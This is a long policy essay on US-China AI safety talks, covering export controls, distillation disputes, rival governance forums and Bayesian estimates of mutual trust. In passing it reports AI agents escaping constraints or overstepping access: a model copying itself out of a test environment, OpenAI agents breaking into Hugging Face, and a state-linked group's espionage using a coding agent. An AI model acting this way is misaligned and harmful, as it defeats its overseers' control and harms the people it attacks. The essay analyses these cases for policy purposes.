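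When a reporter asked about the essay two days later, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI. The state-run Global Times called the plan a Cold War playbook full of provisions for containing China. Both reactions appear in KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The analyst Poe Zhao pointed out to The Indian Express that Guo objected to the framing but took no position on any particular way of pacing development. That leaves Beijing room to accept a different plan. But Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said that China sees AI as a core part of its sovereignty and would not accept a pause shaped by American companies, according to The News International.

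Many Americans disliked the plan for the opposite reason. Trump described calls for his government to slow AI down as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026), published in the British magazine UnHerd, made a similar case. Critics in each country focused on the half of the package that would bind their own side.

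Combining safety talks with chip controls has a serious rationale. A country with a large lead can slow down without falling behind, so the controls might allow time to make AI safe. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden administration, has recommended pairing a narrow safety dialogue with tighter controls. According to Domino Theory, he argued that the wider lead would let the United States write the regulations it thinks best and then push China to adopt them.

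In Roussel and colleagues' model, a wider lead makes the leader more willing to pause and the follower much less willing. If China's agreement is essential, as Amodei says, controls that widen the American lead work against the pacing. They could still help if the United States meant to pause alone or could eventually force China to accept its terms.

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, another American think tank, raised the Chinese objection in an NPR report carried by KPBS. She asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States sought it while restricting China's access to frontier compute. The question has gained force since November, when the US government acted against remote access to chips abroad. Amodei had requested that step, among others, but the government has not adopted his pacing scheme. Nothing suggests that his essay caused the rule. But to an official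 in Beijing, the United States has begun to write into law the part of the plan that burdens China without the part that would burden American companies.

### What each government means by human control

Human control looks like the easiest of the five norms. On 17 July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should "ensure that AI is always under human control". In the next sentence he called on them to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). The second sentence is aimed at export controls, and its placement shows that Beijing presents human control of AI together with opposition to restricting China on security grounds.

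The Chinese word for controllability, *kekong*, can refer to political control or cybersecurity, among other things, according to DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion by scholars published by Stanford University. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, used the wider meaning in a September essay, writing that AI in the hands of hostile forces could threaten China's "political, institutional, and ideological security" and that the newest American models endangered its critical infrastructure. American officials similarly fear a future Chinese model with the hacking skills of Mythos, Anthropic's cybersecurity model.

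Each government regards its rival's strongest system as something that needs controlling. The norm is easy to accept while it remains a general statement, which helps explain why both leaders could endorse it in Shenzhen. It becomes harder to accept once someone has to decide which systems are out of control and who may inspect them. A narrower version, such as keeping a human in charge of nuclear launches, avoids most of this difficulty because it does not depend on what either government thinks of the other's models.

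### Distillation and open access

The United States and China disagree most over a norm banning distillation. In spring 2026 a White House memorandum accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency repeated the charge in a joint advisory and recommended defences. US officials consider distillation a form of theft that weakens American security, and they wanted to raise it in the safety talks.

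China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). A spokesperson called distillation a normal technical and commercial matter and said the American announcements were further proof that the United States sought "technological hegemony" and a monopoly of computing power. In an earlier statement about Moonshot's Kimi K3, the ministry had flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that companies in both countries commonly distil, as the Georgetown University centre CSET notes in its introduction to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The second defence is stronger because distillation is widespread, but it does not support the first.

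Copying an AI model mainly harms the business of the company that built it. It becomes a safety problem if the copy has dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. US officials put the whole subject of copying on the agenda of a safety dialogue, which gave Beijing grounds for its suspicion that "safety" also covers protecting American business.

On open access, the roles reverse and China proposes the norm. In October 2023 Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls for human control and risk testing that Western governments also favour. It also opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and supply-chain barriers that result from technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", Beijing's usual term for sanctions and export controls. Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said in June 2026 that the initiative's purpose was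 an open, fair and non-discriminatory environment for AI, China Daily reported. That autumn, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, warned the United States against drawing an "iron curtain" around AI and proposed that the two countries build guardrails and brakes together, according to *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026).

In Washington, the norm looks like a way around the chip controls. McGuire thinks China sees the American wish for talks as a chance to extract concessions that would close the gap. According to Fudan University, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it would be "dumb" to sell the most advanced technology to a country that could reverse-engineer it and leap ahead. Some Western commentators also see China's free models as a trap that could make other countries dependent on Chinese technology.

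Recent discussions in Beijing suggest that China may support open access to AI only as long as the norm burdens other countries more than it burdens China. In mid-2026 the Commerce Ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including open ones. Officials also discussed making the theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law. No rule is known to have followed, and any limits may apply only to future models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June to cut off foreigners' access to its two strongest models, *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), a commentary in the state-owned China Daily, compared the order to Cold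 War tactics, a comparison that would apply equally to a Chinese limit.

### Competing forums

China and the United States each suspect that the other's preferred forum exists to write the rules. China's is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026. Xi presented it as a response to the needs of the Global South, the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. He promised developing countries 5,000 training course places over five years, and an AI-based weather warning system for 30 countries. The American forum is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI among friendly countries.

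Some people in US policy circles regard WAICO as China's response to Pax Silica, according to Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). But China proposed WAICO in July 2025, five months before Pax Silica began, so the dates do not fit that account of its origin. WAICO's activities give the American suspicion better support, because training courses and free models will accustom officials and engineers abroad to Chinese technology and standards. When a reporter asked whether China was seeking dominance in this way, the Foreign Ministry did not answer the question and said instead that it opposed ideological lines and technological blockades, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026* (2026).

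Chinese commentators say much the same about the United States. The columnist Chen Xia argued that Washington was using the bilateral talks to push through global rules that would permanently disadvantage other nations, Asia Times reported. Some American statements support this view. Bessent spoke of rolling American values out to the world, and McGuire of pushing China to adopt American rules. In May Anthropic published two scenarios for 2028. In the one it preferred, the United States led by 12 to 24 months and dominated the writing of AI rules and standards, according to *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), an article in China's official science newspaper, Science and Technology Daily.

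Trump's rejection of "globalist" regulation at the Asia-Pacific summit can be reconciled with Bessent's position if Trump was objecting to rules that other governments write. In the same speech, Trump also said he wanted to be careful with AI's "bad elements" (The Daily Jagran, 2026). China's positions also seem to conflict, since it calls for a global governance framework but in September signed the Carolina Principles, an American-backed agreement among the G20 economies that discourages regulations specific to AI.

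China and the United States disagree even about the United Nations, which ought to be neutral ground. In 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance. China backs the UN's role, but the US government has treated these bodies as steps towards central control. China's support is partly self-interested, because it can expect many developing countries to side with it in a forum where every country has one vote.

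### How other countries read the norms

Most other governments have declined to choose between the American emphasis on safety and the Chinese emphasis on access. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and in July it adopted a Chinese one on helping developing countries build their AI capacity. Both passed by consensus, and the United States and China each supported the other's text. For a country with few chips and no frontier models, the two resolutions form one bargain in which it accepts safeguards and receives help with the technology.

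Consensus was easy because neither resolution is binding and neither covers military AI. The Assembly faced a harder test in February 2026, when it approved the members of the scientific panel by 117 votes to 2. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Many American allies voted in favour, so they evidently did not see the panel as a Chinese tool or the beginning of global control.

Membership of the rival groupings follows political alignment more closely. According to DW, 12 countries in Asia and 10 in Africa signed the WAICO agreement, as did Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela in Latin America and Belarus, Russia and Serbia in Europe. These add up to the 28 partners that Asia Times counts, so no European Union member is among them. Pax Silica began with close American partners such as Japan, South Korea and Australia.

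India has ties to both sides. It joined Pax Silica in February 2026, and it also belongs to BRICS, the group of large emerging economies in which Xi has proposed a shared community for open-source AI. The Indian government supports global collaboration on safety but prefers flexible governance to strict, uniform rules, according to The Daily Jagran. That puts it near Washington on regulation. But its main problem is getting access to advanced chips and powerful models, and Beijing's language on access is closer to India's. A country in India's position wants to know whether a norm will leave it room to develop, and it can judge either superpower by that standard. It has little reason to ask whether the norm is cooperation or containment.

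### How sincere the Chinese concern is

Either government could use talk of safety against the other, so it matters whether that talk is sincere. An official may sincerely fear rogue AI and also see that the fear is tactically useful. Speeches to foreigners are poor evidence of sincerity or its absence. Rules that a government imposes on its own companies and warnings to its own officials are better evidence, because they have downsides at home.

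By this measure the Chinese concern is partly real. The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which TC260 published in September, is only guidance, but a policy on AI agents that three government bodies issued in May names "operational loss of control" as a risk and requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Chinese officials have also begun drafting a compulsory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, who heads the research group Concordia AI, expects it to be the world's first, according to The Tribune's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

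The warnings have also reached a domestic political audience. According to a November 2026 essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle of AI improving itself, could threaten human survival. Because the journal explains the party line to officials, the essay is better evidence of the party's views than a speech at an international conference, though it does not commit the government to any particular limit.

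*The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, a Korea Times column by Catherine Thorbecke of Bloomberg, cites Concordia AI's finding that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026. This shows growing interest among scientists, although the figure would be easier to interpret beside the growth of AI research as a whole. Chinese companies have a weaker record. Concordia AI found that only five of ten leading developers had published safety results alongside even one release in the past year.

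Another objection concerns what "safety" covers. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, examined standards that China's cyberspace regulator released in March 2025. They list 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. Sample questions, written partly by a body that helped draft the standard, treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. When Colville's team asked three approved chatbots about exchange programmes to preserve Uyghur culture, two gave no information about any programme and the third added praise for government efforts.

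Colville also found that 10 of the 17 companies behind a widely praised Chinese safety pledge in December 2024 had contributed to these standards. Western analysts had taken the pledge as a sign that Chinese developers shared their worries about catastrophe. His evidence suggests the companies may have understood their promise to test models at least partly as a promise to enforce censorship.

This weakens some claims of agreement more than others. An American who reads a Chinese statement that a model has passed its safety tests may learn nothing about whether the model can help build a pathogen. But a party that insists on political control has its own reasons to fear software that nobody can control, so its censorship is not evidence against its concern about runaway agents. Thorbecke, drawing on Concordia's work, also describes a shift in emphasis from what AI systems say to what they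 do. Negotiators can limit the confusion by naming specific dangers, such as a model that copies itself out of a test environment, instead of using the general word "safety".

### How sincere the American concern is

The American record is also mixed. The government has imposed costs on its own companies, as when it made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models in June, which shows that officials took the danger of misuse seriously. But the order is weak evidence of concern for shared safety, because its purpose was to keep the models from foreigners, and a government that cared only about its lead might have done the same. That month's review scheme is voluntary, and its criteria were secret. Trump has called the fear of human extinction a "hoax", and Bessent's stated priority was to preserve the lead.

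American developers and their staff have sounded more worried than their president. More than 1,300 AI company employees signed an open letter warning that the technology could advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, and OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter, according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. Chinese commentators suspect commercial motives. Xiao Qian points out that Anthropic competes with China's open models. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company called for a slowdown in June, days after it had reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion.

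The timing proves little because pressure to raise money can push a company either way, as Zhao told The Indian Express. A company that must show investors growth will rush its products out, while one that cannot pay for compute may delay training, so money alone cannot explain the calls to slow down. Amodei's checkpoints would also restrict Anthropic. He does want to preserve the American lead, but he argues for that openly.

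In the United States, developers ask for limits and the president refuses them, while in China regulators draft limits and half of the leading developers publish no safety results. An American negotiator should therefore worry most about whether Chinese companies will comply, and a Chinese negotiator about whether the US government wants the norm at all.

Chinese scholars have suggested ways to test that American intention. The Fudan researchers regard chip sales as the most easily verified test of both governments' sincerity in the AI talks. Sales are easy to observe, but they are a poor test of sincerity, because a government that truly feared advanced AI might refuse to sell chips for that reason. Xiao Qian makes the more modest proposal that both governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a round of talks. The United States could keep every control and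 would only need to time new ones around the talks. In November, it put the remote-access rule into effect on the day Trump met Xi.

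## How export controls change what each side believes

Chinese officials can draw conclusions about what the US government wants and how long its policies last from four years of export controls. One badly timed rule would be weak evidence of American intentions. The controls have also left Chinese developers more exposed if a safety agreement breaks down, and have given both governments something to trade.

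### The controls since October 2022

The October 2022 rule required a licence to send China any chip that combined high computing performance with links to other chips of 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia then designed chips for China with slower links. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped link speed as a test and adopted performance density, the computing power per square millimetre of a chip, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). It also extended the licence requirements to 43 countries to stop Chinese buyers from ordering through third countries. BIS said the aim was to restrict China's ability to buy or make advanced chips critical for military advantage.

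On 2 December 2024 the Biden administration turned to the supply chain behind the chips. It restricted high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to work at full speed, and added 140 names to the Entity List (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024, *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*). American companies need a licence to supply anyone on that list, and officials usually refuse it.

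The AI Diffusion Rule followed six weeks later. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for 18 close partners, and would also have controlled the weights of advanced models. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but Trump's officials announced shortly before then that they would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

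During 2025 the Trump administration went from tightening chip controls to loosening them. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* recounts that in April it banned exports of the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China to satisfy the earlier rules. In July it told Nvidia that it would license the H20, and in December Trump announced he would allow sales of the much stronger H200. Under the January 2026 rule, officials consider a chip case by case if its total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Close Beijing Summit* (2026) reports that Nvidia must pay the US government 25 per cent of the revenue from these sales.

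In June 2026 the Commerce Department extended the controls to finished models, telling Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. The models returned on 1 July.

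The November 2026 rule covers rented computing power. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if that centre will give subsidiaries of Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance). That limit equals about 760 H100s, or roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. The rule also applies to chips already installed, and data centres that serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

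Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, because US officials see a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies with American parents are exempt if they report each month (National Law Review, 2026). The rule sets a separate licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

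### What the controls reveal about intent

Suppose a Chinese official begins with a belief of 0.5 that the United States seeks only its own security, and otherwise thinks it wants to contain China. A government that sought only security would adopt chip controls with a probability of, say, 0.6. A containing government would do so with a probability of 0.9. Once the controls appear, the official's belief that the United States seeks only security should be

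(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.4

The fall is small because both kinds of government would probably restrict some chips. A government worried only about security has good reasons to restrict them. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding agent to spy on about thirty organisations, and that the agent had carried out most of the tactical work itself, as Woodward and Rogoyski describe.

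The scope of a control can be much stronger evidence. If the United States had only barred sales to military laboratories, the probabilities might be 0.85 and 0.9, and the official's belief would fall only from 0.5 to 0.49. If it had banned all computing exports to China, the probabilities might be 0.2 and 0.8, and the belief would fall to 0.2.

The scope of the November rule supports both readings. In 2023 BIS said its concern was military advantage. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the new text says the restrictions will undermine the ability of companies from countries of concern to train advanced AI models on American chips. The rule applies to every company with a Chinese parent, including those with no military customers. But it exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest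 products to online shoppers. *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Chinese companies can also still rent chips in data centres inside the United States.

The rule looks like an attempt to hold back frontier AI in particular, since a government that wanted to restrain the whole Chinese economy would hardly have left those openings. An American official who sees frontier models mainly as potential weapons will call that security. A Chinese official who expects the same models to run factories and hospitals will call it containment, and neither can prove the other wrong from the text of the rule.

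The timing of an export control is evidence of a government's aims only if a government with different aims would have chosen a different date. If a domestic scandal would have led Washington to issue the same rule in the same week whatever its aims, rivals can't infer those aims from the date.

In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, Chen Hong of East China Normal University also blamed domestic pressure and rivalry between departments, but still called the policy technological containment. If he is right, a president who sincerely wanted a quiet month before a summit might not be able to ensure one, which is more worrying for diplomacy than a deliberate insult would be.

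The damage the rule does may also depend on whether Beijing sees it as new. US officials say it closes a loophole, and Michael Deng of Bloomberg Economics thinks that distinction could decide how much harm it causes. A government that had already banned sales of a chip would very probably ban rentals too, whatever its motive. If the probabilities of a rental ban under the two motives are 0.9 and 0.95, the official's belief falls only from 0.4 to 0.39. If he treats the rule as a fresh decision with the original probabilities, it falls to 0.31. In public, at least, Beijing has chosen the harsher interpretation. The Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*.

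The official's belief about American aims is distinct from his estimate of whether the United States will keep a particular promise. Suppose the United States would keep a safety agreement with a probability of 0.9 if it seeks security and 0.3 if it seeks to contain China. If export controls lower the official's belief that it seeks security from 0.5 to 0.4, his estimate that it will keep the promise falls from 0.60 to 0.54. In the earlier example, the follower's trust threshold was 0.86 with no check, 0.55 with a check on the rival and 0.40 with a check on both. The controls therefore change China's decision only when there is a check on the rival alone. With or without the controls, China would refuse if there were no check and accept if there were a check on both.

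### What they do to Chinese vulnerability

Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress expected rented data centres abroad to supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 per cent, The Business Times reports. Moonshot AI, which usually leaves about six months between major releases, expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

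A developer that needs a year to produce its next model also needs longer to recover from a pause that its rival secretly ignored. This lowers S, China's payoff from showing restraint alone. If S falls from −4 to −6, China's trust threshold rises from 0.86 to 0.89 with no check, and from 0.40 to 0.47 with a check on both countries.

But a shortage of chips also makes an open race less attractive to China, which lowers P. If P falls from 2 to 1 at the same time, the threshold is 0.88 with no check and 0.35 with a check on both. On these figures, the controls make an unverified agreement slightly harder for China to accept and a verified one easier. The benefit for a verified agreement depends on how far P falls. If P falls only to 1.5, the verified threshold is about 0.41, and the controls no longer make that agreement easier to accept. Still, the figures suggest that American officials who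 want to use the controls as pressure for a safety agreement need to offer verification as well.

The controls can also make verification harder. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restrictions push demand out of auditable channels. His best evidence is a smuggling network that the US Justice Department broke up. Between October 2024 and May 2025, the network moved at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips under false shipping papers. Each smuggled chip helps a Chinese developer a little and gives American officials another reason to doubt any Chinese declaration of the country's total compute.

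The November rule has the opposite effect on the legal market. Exporters must now keep records of whether a foreign data centre has checked who owns its customers. This could help the US government learn more about Chinese use of rented chips, unless the customers move to suppliers who keep no records.

### What they teach about whether American policy lasts

The rules have been hard to predict, for example on rented computing. According to WilmerHale, BIS once advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations because the provider ships nothing to the user. In October 2023, BIS barred exports of advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, without saying whether renting out the chips counted. In May 2025, it warned that training a model for a Chinese company could be a red flag for military use. It also backed a bill in Congress to extend its authority to remote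 access, which suggested that it did not yet have it.

BIS now holds that its 2023 rule prohibited the practice all along, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A Chinese company that rented chips in Malaysia, following the best legal advice available in 2024, has learned that American officials can later decide a rule prohibited what it had seemed to allow.

An official in Beijing could fairly ask whether an American promise on AI safety would be any more stable than its export controls. Like most of the controls, the promise would probably rest on the decision of a president or a department, and agencies that disagreed about it could reopen it. The H20 chip went from permitted to banned and back within about three months. The Diffusion Rule remained on the books for almost two years, but nobody enforced it.

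Yet the main US policy has been steady. No administration since 2022 has allowed China to buy Nvidia's best chips, and members of both parties in Congress have pushed for tight controls. Republican John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule, and Democratic senator Maria Cantwell complained that the Commerce Department had done too little. A Chinese negotiator has most reason to doubt the US concessions. If China accepted a lasting limit on training in return for chips, a later president could stop the shipments while inspectors were still visiting Chinese data centres.

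American allies have learned a similar lesson from the order on Anthropic's models. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a producing state can withdraw access within days, even from allies. They advise smaller countries to negotiate guaranteed access and keep open-weight models as a backup. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so an American control meant to keep dangerous abilities from foreigners may increase demand for models that Washington cannot withdraw.

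### What they offer as bargaining chips

The clearest exchange of concessions involved the US Affiliates Rule of 29 September 2025, which extended the restrictions on listed companies to any foreign firm they owned at least half of. On 9 October, China expanded its controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets, weapons and chipmaking equipment. After Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, each government suspended its measure for a year. Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026) describes the suspensions as an exchange. Both suspensions now run into January 2027. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can reimpose its rule without further notice, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026).

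China had built up this leverage gradually. It restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, in August 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025). Caras y Caretas' *China prorroga hasta el 27 de enero la pausa al veto* (2026) reports that China banned exports of both metals and antimony to the United States on 3 December 2024, a day after the new American controls on memory and chipmaking. In April 2025, during the fight over Trump's tariffs, it put controls on seven rare earths.

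China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, and its export controls helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Despite later suspensions of these controls, exporters still need licences and China still bans sales to US military users, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, points out in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

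A tacit bargain then helped sustain the truce. Washington held off new technology restrictions while China kept exporting minerals. By November 2026, American officials were complaining that shipments of rare earth magnets were too slow and too small, and Chinese officials said the remote-access rule broke the leaders' understanding. Nobody has published the terms of the bargain, so both complaints are hard to judge. A vague safety agreement carries the same risk, because each side can believe the other broke its promise even when neither clearly did.

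The US government has also bargained by holding back some restrictions. In 2025 an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List. According to The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026), the Commerce Department had still not listed them by June 2026 because officials feared escalation. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, said trade policy was overshadowing a critical national security tool.

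The dispute over distillation has followed the same pattern. US officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026. The Chinese side defended the technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but promised nothing concrete. On 23 July Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale campaigns, according to Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

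The joint advisory of 8 September said Chinese developers had been extracting abilities from American models since at least late 2024, routing their requests through many channels and sharing premium subscriptions bought in bulk. It added that this was "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry threatened firm countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies. National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the ministry also said it was willing to hold AI talks between the governments. By mid-October the United States had listed no company over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

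Holding back in this way protects the talks, but it may also weaken Beijing's belief that the controls are about security. Washington has suspended one control in exchange for minerals, licensed sales covered by another in exchange for a quarter of the revenue, and shelved a hundred listings to keep the peace. A Chinese official could conclude that the security rationale was never serious. That would go too far, because weapons contain rare earths, and a government may reasonably give up a small protection to gain a larger one. The revenue share is harder to defend on these grounds, since a payment to the Treasury does not make a chip any less useful to the Chinese military.

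### Talks and restrictions since 2024

In each of the six cases below, a US restriction or threat came within a few months of a meeting, usually within three weeks.

| Meeting | What the US restricted | How Beijing answered | What happened to the talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 14 May 2024 (AI) | Revoked some licences to supply Huawei, 7 May | Protested at the meeting against US restrictions on Chinese AI | No second round under Biden |
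| Lima, 16 November 2024 (Biden and Xi) | Memory, chipmaking tools and 140 Entity List additions, 2 December | Banned gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US, 3 December | The leaders' statement on nuclear weapons stood, but no AI talks followed before Biden left office |
| Geneva, 10–12 May 2025 (trade) | Guidance against using Huawei's Ascend chips, the same week | Said the guidance undermined the truce, and kept its April rare-earth controls | Continued in London in June |
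| Madrid, 14–15 September 2025 (trade) | Affiliates Rule, 29 September | Expanded its rare-earth controls, 9 October | Recovered at Busan, where the presidents agreed a truce |
| Washington, September 2026 (Trump and Xi) | No new chip control, but a sanctions threat in July and distillation accusations on 8 September | Denied the charge and threatened countermeasures | Went ahead, and produced the incident channel and a longer truce |
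| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 (Trump and Xi) | Remote-access rule, released 16 November | Threatened countermeasures, then prolonged its minerals suspension on 24 November | Went ahead, with the chip dispute unresolved |

The May 2025 guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips shows that a protest can have a small effect. BIS at first said that using the chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls. After China objected, BIS changed its press release to a warning about the risks. China's Commerce Ministry replied that the guidance was still discriminatory in substance, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct Huawei chip curbs* (2025).

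China's responses have not grown in proportion to the restrictions. It responded to the Affiliates Rule with its broadest rare-earth controls, but has so far responded to the remote-access rule, which threatens a large share of its computing power, only with statements. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that the Commerce Ministry's first statement both threatened countermeasures and called for resolving differences through consultation. A week later, Beijing could have restored its minerals ban by letting the suspension lapse, but it chose to extend the suspension. The extension lasts only until 27 January, so the ban remains a near-term threat.

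These cases show that talks can survive a new restriction, but not how likely a restriction is to end them. All four sets of talks under Trump continued, but even if the four cases were independent, that result would be compatible with a failure rate of about 50 per cent. They aren't independent, because the same two presidents made most of the decisions. Governments also choose when to impose restrictions, and may wait until they expect the other side to tolerate them. Tariffs were changing at the same time, and domestic politics may explain the two cases under Biden, who was near the end of his term.

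Survival is also a low standard. The two presidents met warmly for an hour in Shenzhen while their disputes over chips remained open (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Nobody can know whether they would have agreed on more if the rule had come out in January.

### Whether controls help or hinder a safety agreement

Supporters of the export controls can point out that the AI talks began while the controls were in force. *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that Bessent credited the American lead with making the talks possible. But after the Washington summit, Trump said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He added that the United States would not be putting on the brakes. A lead may make an American government more willing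 to talk but less willing to offer concessions.

The controls could also slow a less careful rival. In July 2026 British and American government testers found that the safeguards on the Chinese model Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. In 41 tests of exploiting flaws in browser software, it never gained full control of the program, while the best closed models did so in about 20, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. If a lack of compute is what keeps the model behind, the controls have given defenders some time. But this evidence doesn't show which country's developers are more careful, because the testers had switched off the safeguards on the American models and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that same month.

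The Cairo Review takes the opposing view, arguing that no set of safety rules for frontier AI can work without the Chinese government and Chinese companies, and that the American effort to hold them back has blocked such rules. It also warns that if each government believes the first to build human-level AI will gain a decisive advantage, the one behind may consider attacking data centres or moving against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips.

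Part of this 2025 argument is now out of date. China has since agreed to an AI dialogue and an incident channel with all the main chip controls still in place. But these commitments require little of either government. Neither has accepted a limit on training, and the objection still applies to an agreement of that kind.

A related worry is that controls push China to do without American technology, and that they lose their value as leverage once it can. The day after the November rule came out, shares in the chipmaker Semiconductor Manufacturing International rose by as much as 9 per cent, while those of the AI developers MiniMax and Z.ai fell by more than 6 per cent. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong told The Business Times that the priority was to wean China off the United States within two to three years. "The timeline has accelerated but hasn't changed," he said. If he is right,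 the controls hasten a policy that China would have pursued anyway. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society argues in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that both governments have overused their supply chains as weapons, because each control invites retaliation without creating stable leverage.

If access to American chips were a strong inducement, China should have bought Nvidia's H200 eagerly once Washington eased its restrictions. But by mid-May 2026, five months after Trump's announcement, Nvidia had not shipped one H200 to any of its ten approved Chinese buyers, according to Tech Times. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* reports that orders were still scarce in November, though Bessent thought Chinese chips were probably many years behind.

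Lizzi Lee writes in the DigiChina discussion that China's leading AI firms want the computing power, but Beijing slowed the purchases while officials argued over whether the chips would deepen dependence on the United States. Aidan Powers-Riggs of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, adds that buying Nvidia's chips also means relying on Taiwan, which may be harder for Beijing to accept.

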